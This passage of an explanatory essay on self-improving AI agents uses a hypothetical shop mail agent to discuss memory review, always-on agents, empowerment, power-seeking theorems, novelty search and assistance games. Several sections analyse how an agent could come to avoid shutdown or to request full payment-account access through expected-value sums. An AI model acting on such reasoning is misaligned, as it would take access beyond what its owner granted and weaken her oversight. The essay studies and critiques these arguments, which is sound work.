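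The wiki did better when an answer depended on several documents. For such questions about company mergers, Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports 87% with the wiki and 73% with direct search. On a task the model could mostly solve by finding one document, the wiki brought no clear gain and still took computing power to build and maintain, as PyTorchKR points out. Much of the mail agent's work looks like the second kind, because a question about one order usually needs one record. A review is more useful for faults like the wrong saw blades from the previous section, which show up only across 30 customers.

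Reviewing old transcripts doesn't always help. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, describes a company that built a product on the idea that old transcripts are valuable. Its agents did no better on software tasks when they could search their past sessions, provided they had other sources of context. Automatic searches for lessons in the transcripts didn't help much either, unless a person took part. This is one firm's experience with programming, where the code preserves most of what a session achieved, while a mail agent's only comparable record is its replies.

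### Moving memories into the weights

A note helps only if the agent finds and reads it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing new knowledge in the model's weights instead. The paper compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its context, but it loses the context when the session ends.

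Training the model on each day's records is the obvious remedy, but it tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. After a week of training on refund messages, the mail agent might get worse at answering messages about spare parts.

Behrouz and colleagues try to avoid this with a model made of blocks that update at different rates. For example, the slowest block might update once every million words and a faster one every 100,000. Fast blocks learn and forget quickly. During "sleep", the model unlocks fresh weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, while the slower block's older weights keep what they already hold. In effect, a smaller version of the model trains a larger one. As part of this training, the smaller version generates a text, and the larger one gets only the beginning and earns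 more reward the closer its continuation comes to the original.

Behrouz and colleagues call the second phase dreaming, though it has little in common with Anthropic's feature of the same name. The model writes practice material, mostly about what it has recently learned, and trains on it without human supervision. They report that sleep helped on tests of taking in new facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and learning continually.

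The mail agent can't do any of this, because it can change only its harness. If it could also change its weights, its owner could no longer undo every mistake by deleting a note. She would have to restore an older copy of the model and lose everything else it learned that night. The second phase could reinforce such a mistake, since a model that has learned something false may write practice material that repeats it.

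### Agents that decide when to act

A memory review changes nothing for customers until the next message comes in, but an always-on agent can act without a message. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the design. Despite the name, the agent is asleep most of the time. When an event wakes it, it does a stretch of work called a run, saves what happened and goes back to sleep.

A message, an alert from another company's computer or a timer can wake the agent. Anthropic advises against letting these events call the agent directly, because two events at once could start competing runs and a crash could lose an event. Instead, each source adds its event to a stored list, called the inbox, and a separate program takes events from the list and wakes the agent. The design also has timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox through which the agent's work reaches people.

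Suppose the courier's system reports at two in the morning that a van has broken down with 40 of the shop's parcels. An agent that only reviews memory would at most write a note. An always-on agent has to decide whether to email the 40 customers immediately, wait until morning or do nothing. If it emails them when it shouldn't, 40 people get an alarming message in the middle of the night, and the agent can't unsend it the way it could correct a note.

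An agent can have either ability without the other. For example, it might respond to events unprompted all day but never review its memory. If an agent has both, a timer can start the memory review like any other job, and the lessons from the review then affect when the agent decides to act.

Anthropic, which sells these models, attributes the renewed interest in always-on agents to recent models' better judgment and lower prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. Lower prices don't settle what an agent should do with its extra runs. That depends partly on which events the owner connects to it. If she connects the courier's alerts but not the website where customers review her tools, the agent may become very good at warning people about delays but never learn that the new secateurs keep breaking.

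### One wrong lesson, 200 replies

Suppose the shop charges £5 for delivery, and the owner waives the charge for a customer whose first parcel arrived broken. That night the agent rereads the conversation and writes "Delivery is free" in the short file that it loads before every message. The next day, 60 of its 200 replies mention delivery, and all 60 are wrong. If the agent had made the same mistake in a single reply during the day, it would have misinformed only one customer.

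Nobody complains about free delivery, so the agent gets no deficiency signal. On the second night, its review turns up 60 conversations in which delivery was free. If the agent trusts whatever appears in most records, it would conclude that the note is well supported. After a week there are 420 such conversations, all repeating the original mistake. A later section covers harmful lessons that enter memory in other ways, including on purpose.

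Anthropic's experiments ran into a milder form of this problem. According to PyTorchKR, the model's unchecked guesses and outdated notes got in the way of later work. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

To find the mistake, somebody needs a link from the note to the word-for-word conversation that produced it, because a summary might have left out the broken parcel. *Auto-Dreamer* and MindMemOS both keep such links, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. The links are useless if the shop deletes its conversations after 30 days but keeps the notes forever.

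The owner also needs dated earlier versions of the notes and a record of which version the agent had loaded for each reply. The earlier versions let her undo the change (discussed in the section on limits), and the record lets her identify the 60 customers to whom the agent had promised something the shop doesn't offer.

A better note would have made the mistake less likely. Thomas recommends separating confirmed decisions from guesses, dating anything that can change, and keeping the document that justifies a rule. A note that the owner waived £5 on one order in June because the parcel arrived broken is much harder to mistake for a policy.

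Even complete records of the agent's own work may not be enough to correct a mistake. Claude could correct its note about Mt. Moon because the session log contained evidence against it. The mail agent's log shows only that the owner waived a charge. If she never typed her reason, the agent has to check the shop's price list to learn that delivery still costs £5.

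## Preparing for needs that nobody has listed

After the depot flooded, the mail agent could predict what 40 customers would ask in the morning, but most needs arise without such warning. The owner may want her agent to be ready for those too, but she can't list needs she hasn't thought of. If she tells the agent to prepare anyway, it must have some way of choosing what to prepare, and the obvious ways all favour having more options and more access.

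### Why nobody can list every need

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook from 1956, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a system needs. He imagined a game in which one player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. Ashby's law of requisite variety covers tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so a given response never has the same result against two disturbances. If the table has r rows and c columns, and every disturbance eventually comes up, the regulator can't get the number of different outcomes below r/c. With nine disturbances and three responses, there will be at least three outcomes. On a logarithmic scale, the law becomes a subtraction:

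variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose the shop gets 64 kinds of message and the agent has 8 kinds of reply. The minimum variety of outcomes is then 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or 8 different outcomes. The owner wants only one outcome, a customer with the right answer, so under Ashby's condition the agent would need 64 kinds of reply.

Real replies are often less specific than that, and Ashby extends the law to allow for it. If each response can produce the same outcome against k different disturbances, the minimum falls to r/(k × c). For example, if each reply works for 8 kinds of message, 8 replies might cover all 64. The short article *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects to Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety, using the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.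 The extended law can account for the bacterium because k can be very large.

Ashby says the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it only describes which tables are possible. The owner therefore can't use it to find out how many kinds of message to expect. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) addresses that part of the problem. It holds that an agent is usually far smaller than its environment. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail. An agent that can't store everything has to choose what to keep.

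*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* goes further and treats an agent as limited, whatever its capacity, because the agent is part of the environment. The mail agent's replies change what customers write. If it starts offering vouchers, customers will soon send messages about vouchers, which no list from the previous month would have included.

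The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a rival to the big world hypothesis. Under it, AI models converge on a shared picture of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent that trains on rich enough simulations might cope with the real world without further learning. But even a very good model of how the world works wouldn't include the details of particular future events, such as the contents of a letter that a supplier will send next Tuesday.

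### What preparation costs

Suppose preparing for a need takes 1 unit of effort and saves 10 units if the need arises. If the probability that it arises is p, the expected saving is 10 × p units, so preparing is worthwhile when p is above 10%.

The mail agent lists fifty possible needs, such as a mower recall, a postal strike or a customer who writes in Polish. Each has a 4% chance of arising this month. Preparing for one of them uses 1 unit of resources and saves 0.4 on average, so preparing for all fifty would use 50 and save 20. On average, two of the fifty will arise this month, and if they are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. The agent can therefore be right not to prepare for any particular need, even though at least one will probably arise.

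A general tool changes the result. Suppose the agent could build one tool that searches every product manual and supplier letter in the shop. Building it takes 3 units and serves 15 of the fifty needs, so the expected saving is 15 × 0.04 × 10 = 6 units, twice what the tool takes to build. In Ashby's terms, the tool has a large k. The calculation assumes that the tool works as well as a specific preparation would. If it saves only 5 units each time, the expected saving drops to 3 and the agent breaks even.

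The tool may also help with needs that nobody has thought of, which is the best argument for it and the hardest to check. If the agent guesses that there are another 15 such needs, also at 4% each, the expected saving doubles to 12. It could take months of mail to show that the guess was wrong.

### Counting reachable states

Some researchers have tried to define readiness without a list of needs. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. They treated the link between an agent and its surroundings as a communication channel, with actions going in and later states coming out. *Empowerment* (2013) defines the measure as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what its sensors register later:

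empowerment = maximum of I(A; S′)

Here I(A; S′) is the information, in bits, that the actions A carry about the later state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. If the mail agent can leave an order in 8 different states, its empowerment is 3 bits. If a new tool also lets the agent choose whether to change the delivery address in each case, it can reach 16 states and its empowerment rises to 4 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that empowerment would be zero if every action led to the same next state.

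*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that the measure depends on the actions an agent could take. The address tool therefore adds its bit even if the agent never uses it.

The definition contains no goal, but somebody still has to decide which differences between states count, and that decision supplies part of the objective. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a sensor that selects the parts of the future state over which the agent's control is measured. Suppose the mail agent can have either 16 styles of greeting or four remedies for a broken tool. If the sensor registers the wording of the reply, the greetings count for 4 bits and the remedies for 2. If it registers only what happens to the broken tool, the greetings count for 0 bits and the remedies still count for 2.

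An agent could instead try to maximise the user's empowerment, but the same problem comes up. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show that such an assistant can prefer an interface with broad influence over irrelevant details to one that lets the user attain every goal she might have. They compare empowerment with a measure based on the probability that a person could attain each goal in a set of candidates. That measure gives no credit for irrelevant details, but it again requires a list of needs. In simulations of small random environments, empowerment and two measures involving goals were correlated, but agreed on the best state only about half the time. They don't claim that any of the three would be a safe objective by itself.

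### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a different measure, which asks how well an agent could do on average if its goal were unknown. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its action determines the probabilities of the next one. A reward function R gives each state a number and represents a goal. The power of a state s is:

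power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state s onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

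Suppose the agent can move from s to any of n final states and stay there, and each has a random reward between 0 and 1. Power is then the expected value of the best of n random numbers, which is n/(n + 1). One final state gives 0.50, two give 0.67, eight give 0.89 and sixteen give 0.94. Going from 8 to 16 options adds one bit of empowerment but only 0.05 to power, because the best of 8 rewards is probably already close to 1.

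Turner and colleagues then prove conditions under which most goals favour keeping options open. They define "most" by swapping a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. If the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, apart from the names of the states, at least as many of these swaps give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Similarly, if one action's options include a copy of another's, the first action is best under at least as many swaps as the second, provided the agent can reach the options behind each action only by taking that action. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time will avoid shutdown if it has several other states it could stay in.

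The shutdown result follows from counting. Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of three other final states, and the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign them. In the other 18, the best plan is to keep running, even if the agent has no built-in wish to survive.

The action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first route is better for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

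### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts perfectly. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks rarely meet the first condition and trained agents rarely meet the second. They also caution that they haven't proved that advanced AI systems will seek power. In a revised version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they add that the theory assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and that this assumption is sometimes false.

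Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaced the requirement of optimal behaviour with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many imperfect procedures have this property, including some that settle for a good enough result, so the paper answers the objection that trained agents are imperfect. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner now calls the focus on optimal behaviour misleading for thinking about AI alignment and recommends the 2022 paper. Its argument still counts possible settings, though, and training doesn't pick a setting at random.

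Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a capable agent that learned its values from reasonably good training isn't merely lucky to prefer shutdown to harming people. He compares it to a person who helps an old lady across the street when they could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of shuffling the values that person places on these outcomes would favour a crime, but that is little evidence of how likely they were to become a criminal. Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too.

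He also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would behave that way, designers could easily keep them out of trouble. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including its behaviour towards shutdown. The mail agent's 16 greetings are also much alike, so counting them as separate options has the same problem.

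Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited claim. He lets an agent rank final outcomes in any way, and counts one situation as more powerful than another if it offers every option the other does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation. But most real choices open some options and close others, so his definition often can't be used to rank them by power. He thinks the result predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, and an agent that handles a shop's inbox is far from having one.

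These are good reasons to doubt that an agent with unknown goals will seek power, but they apply less strongly to an agent told to be ready for anything. The theorems average over goals because an outsider doesn't know what the agent wants. The mail agent would average over its customers' possible needs because its owner told it to, so it could prefer wider access without having any goal of its own that she would object to. Its training might still make it turn down access it doesn't need, and we can't tell from the theorems how a particular language model would behave.

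### Why the same sum favours wider permissions

The search tool cost 3 and had an expected saving of 6. Suppose the mail agent also considers asking for full access to the shop's payment account. The request costs 1, and the access would help with 30 of the 50 needs, because many problems involve a refund, a charge or a supplier's bill. The expected saving is 30 × 0.04 × 10 = 12. The net gain is 3 for the search tool and 11 for payment access, so an agent that relies on this calculation will ask for access.

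The sum leaves out the agent's possible mistakes. If there is a 1% chance that it makes a mistake with the account and loses 2,000 units, the expected loss is 20, and the gain of 11 becomes a loss of 9. A mistake with the search tool would lose very little, so the tool's gain stays close to 3. But nobody has measured the 1% or the 2,000. If the agent estimates them itself, the decision depends on how reliable it thinks it is.

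Neither formal measure solves this problem. Access to the account lets the agent reach more states, including one where the account is empty. That state adds to empowerment like any other. It also adds to power, because some of the reward functions in the average give an empty account a high reward.

Keeping options open can also make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently remove some options, so most reward functions favour leaving it intact for now. For the same reason, the mail agent would archive an old note instead of deleting it. But if the owner took away one of its permissions, the agent would count that as a loss too.

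### Asking, waiting and reversible preparation

The agent could ask the owner what to prepare for. Tarsney relates the value of information to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem. By this theorem, an agent that maximises expected value is never worse off on average for receiving free information, because it can always ignore the information.

Suppose the owner knows from experience that five of the fifty needs each have a 30% chance of arising this month and the other 45 each have a chance of about 1%. About two needs still arise on average. But if the agent asks her which needs are likely, it can prepare for those five, which takes 5 units and saves 15 on average. Without her answer, no specific preparation was worth making, so the question is well worth the 2 units of her time it takes. Asking about each of the fifty needs separately, at 1 unit per question, would take more than the 20 units that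 all fifty preparations would save on average.

She can also answer only the questions the agent thinks to ask. If it asks "What usually goes wrong in March?", she might mention a need that neither of them had listed, but not one she has never encountered.

Waiting until a need appears costs nothing in a month when none does. Over the fifty needs at 4%, the expected loss from waiting is 20 units, while preparing for all of them costs 50. Building the search tool and waiting for the other 35 needs costs 3 + 14 = 17 units, only slightly less than waiting for all fifty. Waiting is therefore a reasonable default for small needs, but a poor one for rare and serious ones. If a faulty mower blade could injure customers and being unprepared would cost 500 units, even a 1% chance justifies spending up to 5 units on a recall notice in advance.

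The agent could also limit itself to preparations it can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, its power in the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent would therefore gain very little power from any single step it could immediately reverse, though the gains from a hundred such steps could add up.

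This would let the mail agent draft a recall notice but not send it. It would also rule out some useful preparations, such as ordering spare blades before the spring rush if the supplier doesn't take returns. The result is about whether the agent can go back, but the owner needs to be able to reverse the step herself. If she lets the agent read customers' payment histories for one night, she can withdraw the access in the morning, but the agent may already have copied what it read into its notes.

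## Whether "better" has a meaning when no objective is stated

The calculations about preparation assumed that meeting a need saved 10 units, and somebody had to choose that number. The owner never gave the agent a number like that. She told it to make itself better, and what the agent should do depends on why she didn't say what counts as better.

### Four ways to leave an objective out

A shop owner who states no objective may have no preference at all, and be as happy with an agent that answers in rhyme as with one that gets refunds right. In that case, no change to the agent could be a mistake. But almost all shop owners have some preference about what their agent does.

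She far more likely has a standard that she hasn't put into words. She wants correct answers and few complaints, and she would recognise a bad reply. That standard is an implicit objective, and the agent can get it wrong.

She may also have only just taken over the shop and not know yet whether her customers care more about speed or detail. In that case, she expects the agent to learn this from her corrections over the coming months, so a change that looks good tonight may turn out to be a mistake in the spring.

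Someone may instead want the agent to choose what to get good at. Suppose it chooses speed and soon answers every message within ten seconds. It has improved by its own standard, but it can't use that standard to judge whether speed was a good choice. If it had a reason for preferring speed to accuracy, that reason is another standard, which must have come from somewhere, such as its training.

The instruction "make yourself better" fits all four situations, but the right behaviour differs between them. For example, the agent should ask questions in one but is free to write poetry in another.

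### Is there a general standard?

If "better" meant the same thing for every agent, the owner's silence wouldn't matter, because the agent could simply get better at problems in general. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out the simplest version of this idea. The theorem is about procedures that look for a good option by trying one after another, never the same one twice. A problem f gives every option a score. For any two procedures a₁ and a₂ and any number of tries m:

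sum over all f of P(scores seen | f, m, a₁) = sum over all f of P(scores seen | f, m, a₂)

So if every possible problem counts equally, all procedures do equally well on average, including one that picks at random.

For example, the mail agent might have three draft notes and time to test two. Each note either helps or doesn't, which makes eight possible cases. One procedure tests notes 1 and 2. Another tests note 3, then note 2 if note 3 helped or note 1 if it didn't. Each procedure finds a helpful note in six of the eight cases.

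The result depends on the uniform average. If notes 1 and 2 are both about refunds, they may either both help or both not help. Then only four cases are possible, and the first procedure succeeds in two of them and the second in three. Real problems have regularities like this, so the theorem doesn't show that general-purpose improvement is impossible. But calling one procedure better than another requires deciding which problems count and how much.

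Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do that in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave simple environments more weight:

intelligence of π = sum over all environments ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and V(π, ν) is its expected reward in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

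This measure would give the mail agent little guidance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need a program longer than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones that need a shorter program. A program that simulated the shop and its customers would be far longer than 100 bits, so learning how long the bank takes over refunds would barely change the agent's score. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that no computer could run. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because other agents start out knowing much more about our particular world. The measure also takes the goals as given, since each environment comes with its own rewards.

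### What the reference machine decides

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so measuring it requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because switching machines changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that under Legg and Hutter's measure, the choice can determine whether an agent scores near the top or the bottom of the scale.

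Leike and Hutter's proof starts from any behaviour a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing. They then describe a world that carries on as it otherwise would while the agent does nothing, but in which the agent's reward drops to zero forever the first time it acts. On an ordinary machine, this world needs a fairly long program and so gets little weight, but they construct a machine on which it gets nearly all the weight. On that machine, doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as they like.

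They also show that AIXI can get stuck doing nothing if its own beliefs come from such a machine. An agent that obeys the trap's rule sees exactly what it would see if there were no trap, so it never gets evidence that the trap isn't real. Suppose it starts out about 99% sure that the trap is real. It then expects at most 0.0099 from breaking the rule, so it will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that. This supposedly ideal agent can score close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary machine.

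Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural choices, but "natural" has been hard to define. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable average over all machines and found that none exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate into an ordinary one, but somebody still has to choose the ordinary one.

A more modest standard, which needs no weights, would call a change better if it helps in at least one environment and does no harm in any other. Leike and Hutter prove that no change meets this standard across all computable environments. Wherever the old and new behaviours differ, some possible environment rewards the old one forever and gives the new one nothing. In some possible world, for example, the shop's bank does pay refunds in five days and the corrected note misleads everybody. An agent that kept only changes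 that do no harm in any possible world would never change. The programmer's rule that no old test message may get a worse reply works only because somebody picked a limited set of real messages.

So the idea of intelligence doesn't supply a standard for "better". That is less of a problem in a shop than in the mathematics, because the shop's mail, policies and bank rule out nearly all the strange environments that the proofs rely on. The ten-day figure is better than the five-day figure for almost any goal the owner could plausibly have, but the facts about the bank don't help decide whether replies should be shorter.

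### Novelty search

Dropping the objective may also help even when one is available, because a search that always moves towards its target can get stuck in places that look close to it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like moving away from the goal.

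Their alternative, novelty search, rewards behaviour for being different from earlier behaviour. In their main experiment a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze. The method starts with 250 simple networks, lets each one drive for a fixed time and records where the robot ends up. Each network then gets a novelty score:

novelty of x = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

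The neighbours come from the current networks and from an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they first appeared. In the maze, the distance between two robots is the squared distance between the points where they stop. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 unit from both of its nearest neighbours scores 1, and a robot that stops 5 units from both scores 25. The highest-scoring networks produce slightly altered copies, very novel networks enter the archive, and the process repeats. Networks can gain connections over time, so simple behaviours tend to come first.

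Lehman and Stanley compared this method with two variants, one that rewarded robots for finishing near the exit and one that picked parents at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

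(Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for closeness in the hard maze as 4 of 40, which makes no real difference.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the search for the exit about 56,000. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, networks from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for networks rewarded for distance.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, suggest that searching for a fixed objective may limit what anybody can achieve. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers, they extend the argument to human achievements and call objectives a "powerful security blanket". They point out that nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to invent rock and roll, yet jazz and blues led to it. Such examples are much weaker evidence than the maze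 results, since we hear about the aimless searches that led somewhere and rarely about the rest.

### What novelty search still takes from its designers

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search rewarded robots for stopping in new places in a maze, not for finding the exit. Reaching the exit could still earn a reward, because the exit was one of the places where a robot could stop. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain" and that it biases the search. When they measured a robot's behaviour only by its distance from the exit, robots in quite different parts of the maze counted as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

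The measure didn't have to be precise. The method worked when the system could only tell which quarter of the maze a robot had stopped in, and also when it compared 200 points along each robot's route, which allowed routes to differ in an enormous number of ways. But all of these versions measured position. If the system had measured how often a robot turned left, we would have much less reason to expect a robot to reach the exit.

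The outer walls mattered even more. With two of them gone, a robot could always end up somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5% of those runs. Rewarding closeness did no better, so the result doesn't justify going back to a target, but it does show how much novelty search had depended on the maze being enclosed.

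Lehman and Stanley suggest that where a domain has no natural boundaries, a minimal criterion could replace them. Only candidates that meet it may produce offspring, however novel the others are. In nature, the criterion is being able to reproduce. A viability condition like this can contain most of an objective. If the mail agent may try any new way of replying as long as the customer gets a correct answer, the owner has told it that correct answers come first.

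Without such a condition, the mail agent would face the same problem as in the maze without outer walls. It could write endless replies of a kind no customer has seen before, such as replies in Latin, in verse or with the sentences in reverse order, but hardly any would help a customer with a broken mower.

Novelty is also an objective in the sense used here, since it ranks one change above another. Lehman and Stanley call it one when they write that the method solves the maze "when finding novel behavior is the objective". They removed the target, but somebody still had to check whether a robot had reached the exit, or the search would have gone on after it succeeded. They warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, and they recommend handing its most promising results to an ordinary search with a target. For the owner, that could mean letting the agent draft unusual changes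 at night and judging them herself in the morning.

### PowerPlay

An agent that chooses its own objectives could also be required to keep what it has already learned, as in Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011). PowerPlay repeatedly searches for a new task paired with a change to the agent. It accepts a pair if the agent can't do the task before the change, can do it afterwards, and can still do every task it has learned so far. It first tries pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so the agent always learns the simplest thing it can't do yet. Doing an old task faster can also count as a new task.

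If an agent can do everything it could do before and one thing more after each step, "better" has an exact meaning without anybody listing the tasks. This also gives the agent some protection against forgetting.

The order in which PowerPlay finds tasks depends on how short their descriptions are, and therefore on the language used to describe them, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. The mail agent might learn to sort customers by the number of vowels in their names long before it learns the courier's rules for heavy parcels, and each skill would count as one step. PowerPlay can accept tasks from a user, which would solve the problem if the owner had a list to give it. Even the Gödel machine's proofs need a utility function that defines what counts as a helpful change.

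### Open-endedness, and who is watching

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argue that any AI far beyond human ability would have to keep making discoveries. They call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer, a definition that also doesn't depend on a list of tasks. The observer sees everything the system has produced up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is.

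novel: for every T after t, some later T′ has expected loss(t, T′) > expected loss(t, T)

learnable: expected loss(t′, T) < expected loss(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Suppose the owner reads the mail agent's notes once a month. After she reads January's notes, her predictions for March have a loss of 0.5 and her predictions for June have a loss of 0.7, so the later notes are harder for her to predict. Once she has also read February's notes, her loss for March falls to 0.4, so reading more notes improves her predictions. If both patterns continue, the agent is open-ended to her.

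Each condition rules out cases the other would allow. Random static soon stops being novel, just as it stops earning a reward from Schmidhuber's curiosity signal. If someone keeps switching a television from one arbitrary kind of noise to another, the noise stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as open-ended within its one game. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. They also cite AdA, an agent that trained on billions of variants of tasks in a simulated world. Its novelty levelled off after about a month, because the tasks weren't rich enough and the network wasn't large enough.

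The definition doesn't specify the observer, which Hughes and colleagues call "a free parameter of great importance". They illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new but learn nothing. An alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand the designs but wouldn't be surprised. An engineering student would be surprised and would learn, so of the three, the system is open-ended only to the student.

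The observer also decides what to predict. Hughes and colleagues say that the loss function in their definition captures what interests the observer, because it picks out the features the observer finds useful to learn about. An owner who tries to predict the wording of replies and an owner who tries to predict how many customers come back will find different agents open-ended. Hughes and colleagues allow any observer in principle, but they give priority to human observers for safety and usefulness.

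In practice, a person can't watch every step, so Hughes and colleagues suggest a stand-in observer inside the system, which could be a language model. They think language models have picked up much of what people find interesting from the huge amount of human writing they learned from. That seems plausible, but what interests people in general may not interest the owner of this shop. When the mail agent's own model decides which changes are interesting, its dispositions again supply the objective.

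The definition does not require the results to be good for anyone. A mail agent that kept inventing new ways to talk customers out of refunds could surprise its owner every month and teach her something each time. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and they say that how to direct such a system without ending its open-endedness is an open problem.

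### Pointing at an objective without stating it

If the owner has an objective, or will have one, she could give the agent a way to learn it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a range of guesses and narrows them down by watching what she does.

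Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the mail agent is considering vouchers for late parcels. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner would like this, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would cost her 20. The options are:

send the vouchers: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

do nothing: 0

ask, and send them only if she agrees: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

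Asking is best, and if the agent had already begun, letting her stop it would also be best. An agent that was certain she wanted vouchers would gain nothing by asking. Asking also helps less if she sometimes answers wrongly. If she does so with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 14e, which is worse than doing nothing once e exceeds about 43%.

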